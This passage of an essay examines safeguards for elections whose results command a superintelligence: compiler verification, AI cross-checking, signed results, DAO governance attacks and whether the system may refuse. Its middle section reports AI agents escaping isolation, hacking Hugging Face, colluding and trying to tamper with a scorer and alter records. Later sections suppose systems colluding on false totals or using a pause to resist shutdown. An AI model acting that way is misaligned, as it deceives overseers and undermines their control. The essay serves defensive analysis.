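1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the suspect compiler itself. If the result differs from the suspect, something varies between runs, and the testers have to find and remove the cause first.
2. Compile the same source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave like the suspect, although its machine instructions look different.
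3. Use the new compiler to compile the source code once more.
4. Compare the final file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The new compiler and an honest suspect follow the same source code, so they must produce the same output from the same input. The suspect takes no part in the second and third steps, so it cannot add anything to the final file. If the suspect contains hidden instructions, the two files will differ. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, with the widely used gcc as the second compiler.

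The second compiler only has to be free of tricks that affect this test. A match shows only that the machine instructions correspond to the source code, so people still have to read that source for anything malicious. Wheeler also describes an attacker who puts malicious code into one version's source and removes it from the next, so testers should repeat the test for every release. Most voters would never run the test, but organisations they trust could run it and publish a short fingerprint of each tested file, which anyone could compare with the fingerprint of their own copy.

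Wheeler suggests choosing a second compiler that differs as much as possible from the first in its maker, its age and the hardware it runs on. Age matters most here, because a compiler built before the superintelligence existed cannot contain a trick that the superintelligence invented. Wheeler warns against downloading old versions, since an attacker could have altered them, and prefers protected original copies. Officials would therefore have to lock away old compilers and computers before anyone switched the superintelligence on.

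Those computers could also run the checker. If an old computer took one second to check each ballot's proof, it would need 116 days to check 10 million ballots, but 100 such computers could finish in just over a day.

### If the system also designs the chips and reports the news

Wheeler's test compares files, so it can't detect a chip that gives wrong results while every file is correct. If the superintelligence has designed most of the processors on sale, a hidden circuit could recognise the checker and change "reject" to "accept". Using hardware from several makers would not help if the superintelligence had designed all of it.

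People can count paper ballots by hand, but they cannot do the checker's calculations that way. A typical proof requires raising a 617-digit number to an exponent of about 77 digits. That takes about 380 multiplications, each made up of about 380,000 single-digit products. At one product per second without a break, a person would need more than four years, and every ballot needs several such calculations. Officials could use chips made before the superintelligence existed, but once those wore out, they would need a factory whose designs and tools the system had never touched.

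A correct result also has to reach the public. If the system runs the news services, search engines and phone networks, it can show each voter a different version of the bulletin board, or report a false total or that the checkers rejected an honest count. Voters who checked with a chatbot or search engine would get their answer from the same system.

The polling stations could send their totals on paper. Each of the 13,000 stations would give its signed total to two people from opposing sides, who would carry it to one of 100 regional halls. People in each hall would add about 130 totals by hand, and couriers would take the 100 regional totals to a national meeting. Everyone involved could bring home a printed list of all the station totals, and voters could check their own station's total against the sheet on its door. This might take a few days, and the system could spread false reports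 during that time. But it would have to persuade people to disbelieve neighbours who had been at the count.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that having many overseers may help less as the system they oversee becomes far more capable than they are. When institutions oversee someone of roughly their own ability, a court may catch what an auditor misses. Against a far more capable system, the separate checks weaken together because they all depend on the same human ability to follow what it is doing. In an election, the overseers might even depend on the same phones, though checks that need only pencils and people who can read are an exception.

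### The break-in of July 2026

AI systems have already attacked a mechanism that judged them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, with some safeguards off and in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got round the isolation and broke into the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI calls this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

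For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in his summary that the agents had already found a general way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. The agents wrongly expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common purpose they gave for the attack in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

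The agents also tried to alter records of what they had done, though Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, thinks they could easily have hidden their tracks better if they had been trying to fool human investigators (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). She considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. A commenter on her essay suggests a simpler reading, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Both estimates are personal judgements.

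The agents attacked the scorer because their success depended on it. A superintelligence would have a similar reason to attack the count in an election that commands it if its success depended on the result. Its developers could create that dependence by accident. Suppose commands expire unless voters renew them, and the developers treat each renewal as a sign of good work when they train the next version, which makes the vote the system's score. Developers should therefore never train the system on election results.

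The incident shows that a system can pursue its assignment by corrupting the judge, even when nobody has told it to and it doesn't want power. It does not show that an obedient superintelligence would interfere with a vote, because the agents were assigned to hack and had reduced safeguards, and nothing in the findings suggests that they cared who gave them orders.

It also shows how hard it is to infer a system's purpose from its actions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agent was seeking the tests' solutions. METR's team, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that most wanted information about the scorer. Election officials who saw only what a system had done to their servers might misjudge its aim in the same way.

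The investigators were also limited in what they could examine. Exame reports that some of the activity was missing from the logs and that the team used other AI agents to help examine the records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants independent researchers to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Inspectors of a system that handles ballots would need at least that much access.

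OpenAI first understood the break-in mainly as a security failure. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over its safeguards. He alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. He also alleges that an agent escaped during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours. No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman said that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI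 over Hugging Face hack* reports. An average polling station could finish its count in two hours, so an alarm has to halt the count automatically.

### Several AI systems that check one another

Officials could use AI systems from rival builders, much as they use counters from rival parties. Each system would count the ballots, review the voter roll and look for fraud by the others. A system that caught another cheating could point people to fraud they might never have found themselves.

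Suppose officials use three systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. If the officials accept any result that two of the three report, corrupt systems have a 2.8% chance of controlling the result. If they accept a result only when all three agree, and otherwise count the paper by hand, a false result requires all three systems to be corrupt, which has a 0.1% chance. One corrupt system can then always force a hand count, but this only delays the result.

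As with trustees, a shared weakness would undo most of this protection. If there is also a 5% chance that something the systems share has corrupted all three, the chance of an undetected false result rises to about 5%. The builders may use the same training data, chips and programming tools, or train their systems on each other's output.

The systems could also collude. In July, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found ways to communicate, and some ended their own tasks early to gather information for the rest. Human conspiracies often fail because someone backs out, but copies of one AI system might all keep to the plan. Greenblatt attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the research model, both from OpenAI. The incident is therefore strong evidence against using copies of one system to check each other, but much weaker evidence against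 using systems from rival companies.

If the systems have aims of their own, they might gain more by agreeing on a false result and sharing the benefits than by exposing each other. Officials would see three matching totals, just as they would in an honest election. Officials would still need to audit some of the paper ballots each time, without telling any of the systems beforehand which ballots would be drawn.

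### A guardian that leaves the vote alone

The last arrangement gives the superintelligence a standing order to protect elections and never to influence them. The best argument for it is that attackers may also have very capable systems, and human officials may be unable to stop them. An obedient superintelligence could find malware on millions of phones and expose every false credential, and nobody would have to pay 52,000 counters.

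The two halves of the order conflict. Suppose the guardian detects that someone cast 200,001 ballots against the command in the names of abstainers. The command loses if the guardian leaves those ballots in and wins if it removes them. But a guardian that wanted the command to win could also delete 200,001 genuine ballots and give the same explanation, and outside observers could not tell which had happened.

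A system that runs much of a country also cannot avoid influencing turnout. If it manages the trains, a delay on one line could keep some voters at home, and the command would fail if 3.9% of its supporters stayed away. The delay might really be due to maintenance. Officials could publish the timetable and repair schedule a month before each vote and forbid changes to them, but the guardian would still decide how to respond to a breakdown.

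If the guardian fails, there may be no sign of it, because the system that rigged the vote would also be the one looking for evidence of rigging. Rost proposes a test for any such arrangement, which is that overriding the system must not require greater abilities than the people overriding it have. A guardian that only another superintelligence could catch or remove fails that test, however well it has behaved so far.

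The guardian could still be useful if it could only report what it found. In the example, it would give both sides the list of 200,001 suspect ballots before certification. Observers would visit 300 of the named voters, chosen by dice, and ask whether they had voted. If most said no, officials would set the ballots aside while the courts decided. If most said yes, everyone would know that the guardian had made a serious mistake or lied. But it could also stay silent about a fraud it favoured, so officials would have to run every other check as though it had reported nothing.

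## Turning the result into a command

After an ordinary election, people put the result into effect. Officials certify the count, courts hear complaints, and civil servants and soldiers follow the winner because they know who won. A superintelligence would learn the result from a message. An attacker who forged that message could make the system carry out a command that nobody had voted for, even if no ballot was altered and the count and audit were perfect.

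### Proving that the message is genuine

The election commission could sign the result digitally, and the system could obey any command with a valid signature. But then anyone with the private key would have as much power over the system as 10 million voters. An attacker could steal the key, bribe the person who keeps it or, with a powerful enough computer, calculate it from the public key.

In 1979 Leslie Lamport described a kind of signature that depends only on a scrambling function. It suits a yes-or-no vote well.

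1. Before the vote, the commission picks two long random numbers. One will mean "passed" and the other "failed".
2. It scrambles both and publishes the outputs, but keeps the numbers secret.
3. Technicians from both sides load the two outputs into the system, together with the exact text of the proposal.
4. After the audit, the commission reveals the number for the true result and destroys the other.
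5. The system scrambles the revealed number and checks which output it matches.

A forger would have to find a number that the function scrambles into the output for "passed", which is practically impossible if the numbers are long enough and the function is sound. Reusing a certificate from an earlier vote would also fail, because each vote has its own numbers.

The third step is the weak point. Anyone who can replace the stored outputs, as the system's developers might be able to, can write their own commands. Changing what the system accepts as proof should therefore be at least as hard as passing the largest command.

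### Organisations that obey their votes automatically

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), the blockchain groups whose voting power people can rent, are the closest working precedent. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 of the richest. Half hold their votes on the blockchain, and in nearly all of these anyone can trigger the program that checks the totals and carries out the decision, so no one has to be trusted to report the result accurately. In the other half, members vote elsewhere and rely on a trusted party to carry out the decision, which that party can refuse to do.

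Votes in a DAO usually come with its tokens, so an attacker can buy votes by buying tokens. An election with one vote per person doesn't have this weakness, but it faces the same problem once a bad proposal has won.

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency, lost about $182 million in this way. Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, explains that an emergency rule let a proposal take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted two proposals. One would give $250,000 to Ukraine, and the other would empty the treasury. A day later he took out a flash loan of more than $1 billion, a type of loan that the borrower repays within the same transaction. This gave him about 79% of the votes for long enough to trigger the emergency rule. Emptying the treasury took 13 seconds, according to Morris (2022), in *Hackers stole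 $182 million in crypto*.

*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the attacker made about $76 million after his costs. Beanstalk's developers offered to let him keep 10% if he returned the rest, and later raised money to replace what he had taken. They also abolished voting on the blockchain and planned to put nine members in joint control, according to Beanstalk Farms (2022). The project reopened in August, almost four months after the theft.

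In May 2023, an attacker took control of voting at Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, through a proposal that its members had approved. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how the attacker copied an earlier, harmless proposal and added a function that let him delete the approved program and put another in its place. The new program gave him 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 genuine votes.

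The members regained control only because he then proposed to give it back. They approved his proposal on 26 May, six days after the takeover, with 517,000 votes in favour and none against, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). He had already taken 483,000 tokens and exchanged most of them for about $890,000.

The attacker at Tornado Cash left the vote intact but changed what the members had voted for. A command that told a superintelligence to "follow the plan on the ministry's website" would have the same flaw, since someone could edit the website after the vote. The text that technicians load therefore has to be complete and refer to nothing that can change. Voters also need time to read it closely. Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces 'malicious' governance attack, researchers warn* describes a later proposal that was presented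 as setting new fees. Security researchers said it would have replaced the organisation's main address with an attacker's address that began with the same 15 characters.

People still disagree about whether Compound, a lending service, was attacked. In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys proposed moving 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into its own investment scheme. The proposal passed by 51.84% to 48.16% (Haig, *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*). Pahari and colleagues found that 29 linked addresses had been buying tokens for four months. Two similar proposals had failed, so opponents probably expected the third to fail. About 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes.

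Two days later the group agreed to give up the transfer in return for a new product that would pay the token's holders, as Unchained and The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) report. Compound then gave someone the power to veto proposals. Late surges of this kind depend on a running tally, which an election with encrypted ballots does not publish.

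The most recent large case involved no trick. On 30 June 2026 somebody proposed sending BonkDAO's treasury to their own address, and the proposal stayed on a public forum for a week. Rekt's *BonkDAO* reports that a buyer acquired 882.1 billion tokens in the last two days, just above the minimum of 879.95 billion. The vote closed on 6 July with 2.9% turnout, and the treasury was emptied in the same block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain processes together. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reports that the wallet behind the vote had acquired about $8 million worth of tokens.

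### What each safeguard costs

Several bodies could certify the result instead of one. For example, five bodies could each hold their own pair of secret numbers, and the system could require four to agree. If each has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that four or more would certify a false result is about 0.003%. But if each also has a 5% chance of refusing to certify a true result, the chance that two or more would refuse and block it is 2.3%, or about 12 times in ten years of weekly votes. An attacker with the placeholder budget could also offer four of them $315 billion each, so the bodies, like the trustees, need to be independent of one another.

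A waiting period gives people time to find fraud before the result takes effect. Pahari and colleagues found that nine of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain have no waiting period, and the others wait one to three days. DAO members who dislike a decision can use that time to withdraw their money, but nobody can opt out of what a superintelligence does.

A waiting period helps only if somebody is watching and has the power to stop the command. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance noticed a suspicious proposal aimed at a treasury of about $1.2 million, with less than 48 hours left, according to Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*. In March 2024 Feichtinger and colleagues listed Hifi Finance as having a waiting period but no guardian who could cancel a proposal. In October 2026 a last-minute vote there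 gave an attacker control and about $1 million was moved, by one researcher's account in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*. At Yuan Finance, someone had a veto but failed to use it.

Waiting is dangerous in an emergency. If infections double every week, a three-week wait before fighting an epidemic means eight times as many cases. An emergency route would shorten the wait, but Beanstalk's attacker used its emergency route. It would be safer to let the system prepare during the wait, for example by making a vaccine without giving it to anyone.

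A window for legal challenge lets a court examine evidence that the auditors did not have. Some DAOs require a deposit from anyone who asserts or disputes a result, and the loser forfeits it. In a public election, a deposit would shut out poor challengers without deterring rich ones. A court could instead hear only challenges that involve enough votes to change the result. The court may itself be attacked, since bribing five of nine judges is easier than switching 100,001 votes. If the court can order a recount or a new vote but not declare a winner, a corrupt majority can delay a command but cannot issue one.

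A turnout minimum stops a small group from passing a command while most people aren't paying attention, but it also lets opponents defeat a command by not voting. For example, with 13 million people on the roll and a 50% minimum, a command could have 5.1 million supporters and 4.9 million opponents. If all the opponents boycotted the vote, turnout would be 39% and the command would fail. Requiring a minimum number of votes in favour instead, such as a quarter of the roll (3.25 million), avoids this because opponents gain nothing by abstaining.

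The second kind of minimum also makes ballot stuffing harder. If only 2 million people vote and 980,000 of them support a command, an attacker can pass it under a simple majority with 40,001 false ballots. With the minimum, the attacker needs 2.27 million. But BonkDAO had a minimum of this type, and a buyer bought enough votes to meet it in order to get the treasury. The minimum should not apply to votes that cancel a command, because it would make a false command that had passed hard to remove.

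Finally, the rules must state what happens if the dispute is still open when the waiting period ends. If the earlier situation continues by default, anyone who prefers it can win by creating enough doubt. This matters most in votes on whether to stop something. For example, if the disputed vote was on cancelling a project that permanently alters the climate, the project could do so before the dispute is resolved. A better default is whichever course people can still undo. The system would not start a disputed project, and it would suspend the irreversible parts of a project that voters may have cancelled. Opponents could still use false complaints to delay a project, so the rules should require a new vote on paper within a few weeks.

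### Four weeks from the close of voting

Suppose the scanners report 5.1 million votes for a command and 4.9 million against, but a fault switched 80,000 records from against to for. The command still won on the paper ballots, by 5,020,000 to 4,980,000. The rules set the limits in the timetable below, and the system keeps following its earlier commands throughout.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
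| Sunday, 20:00 | Voting closes. People from both sides sign for the number of ballots in each box, mix them and scan them. |
| Monday, 09:00 | The scanners' records are final. Officials roll dice to choose 1,436 ballots, enough for a risk limit of one in a million. |
| Monday, 15:00 | After 718 ballots, auditors have found six recorded for the wrong side. Officials order a full hand count. |
| Wednesday | About 52,000 people read every ballot. The command wins by 40,000 votes. |
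| Friday | Four of the five bodies reveal their numbers for "passed". The system starts preparations that people can undo. |
| Day 19 | The period for legal challenges ends. Opponents have asked for a second count at 200 stations. |
| Day 26 | The deadline for the court's ruling. The second count has changed 90 votes, and the court lets the result stand. |
| Day 28, 20:00 | The system carries out the command. |

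Each of the six errors adds 341 ballots to the sample, raising it from 1,436 to about 3,480. At this error rate, every further 100 ballots checked would add about 270 more to the sample, so the audit cannot finish.

If the fault had switched 200,000 records instead, the hand count would have shown that the command lost 4.9 million to 5.1 million, and the bodies would have revealed their numbers for "failed". If the system had acted on the scanners' total as soon as it appeared, as BonkDAO's program did, by then it would have been carrying out a rejected command for three days.

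With weekly votes, three more would close before this command took effect, and voters could cancel it in any of them. A cancellation would also need certifying, so the rules should freeze a command as soon as the first count shows that voters have cancelled it.

### Whether the system may refuse

The system should always ignore a message without valid certificates, which takes no judgement. A command with valid certificates is harder to handle if the system believes the vote was won by fraud. For example, it may have noticed that 200,001 of the ballots came from people who were abroad or dead.

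The DAO takeovers are a reason to let the superintelligence refuse to carry out a vote's result. Beanstalk's program moved the money because the proposal had met every rule, and it could not take into account that the votes were borrowed. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens. In each of the five that failed, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. A superintelligence would probably detect fraud better than any such party. If one captured vote could give the attacker permanent control, a last check before execution would be very valuable.

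The argument against letting the system refuse fraudulent commands is that it would then decide which commands are fraudulent. It could annul any vote, including one to limit its own powers, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether its reasons were honest. People also disagree about what counts as fraud in borderline cases. Pahari and colleagues mention Venus, a DAO where a proposal to hand over the treasury had most of the votes cast when someone with a veto cancelled it. Most people would approve of that veto, but they would agree less about Compound, where the winners had bought their tokens on open markets. After BonkDAO lost its treasury, an adviser to another cryptocurrency project asked whether this was "just a functioning DAO".

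If the system has a right to refuse, someone who lost an honest vote could plant evidence of fraud so that the system cancels the result. This may be much easier than switching 100,001 votes.

Even a very accurate system would often be wrong when it refused a result. Suppose one vote in 100 is fraudulent, and the system detects 95% of frauds but wrongly suspects 2% of honest votes. In ten years of weekly votes, it would stop about five frauds and annul about ten honest results.

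Letting a fraud through is worse than wrongly blocking an honest vote, because people can repeat the vote but may never recover from the fraud. This favours letting the system pause a command but not cancel it. Like a guardian that only reports fraud, the system would publish its evidence for people to check. If the evidence held up, the court would order a new vote on paper. If not, the system would have to carry out the command.

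If the pause could last indefinitely or be renewed, it would amount to a veto, so the rules might allow one pause of 14 days for each vote. The bodies that certified the result should not review the evidence, because the system may suspect them. A panel drawn by lot from the voter roll, and advised by experts from both sides, would be harder to corrupt in advance.

Pausing also cannot apply to every command. If people vote to restrict the system or switch it off, a 14-day pause would give it time to act on its own interest in the outcome. Those commands should take effect as soon as the bodies certify them, even if the system reports fraud. An attacker could then switch the system off by stealing a vote, which might do great harm if hospitals and power stations depended on it. But people could switch it on again, and the attacker would not control it in the meantime.
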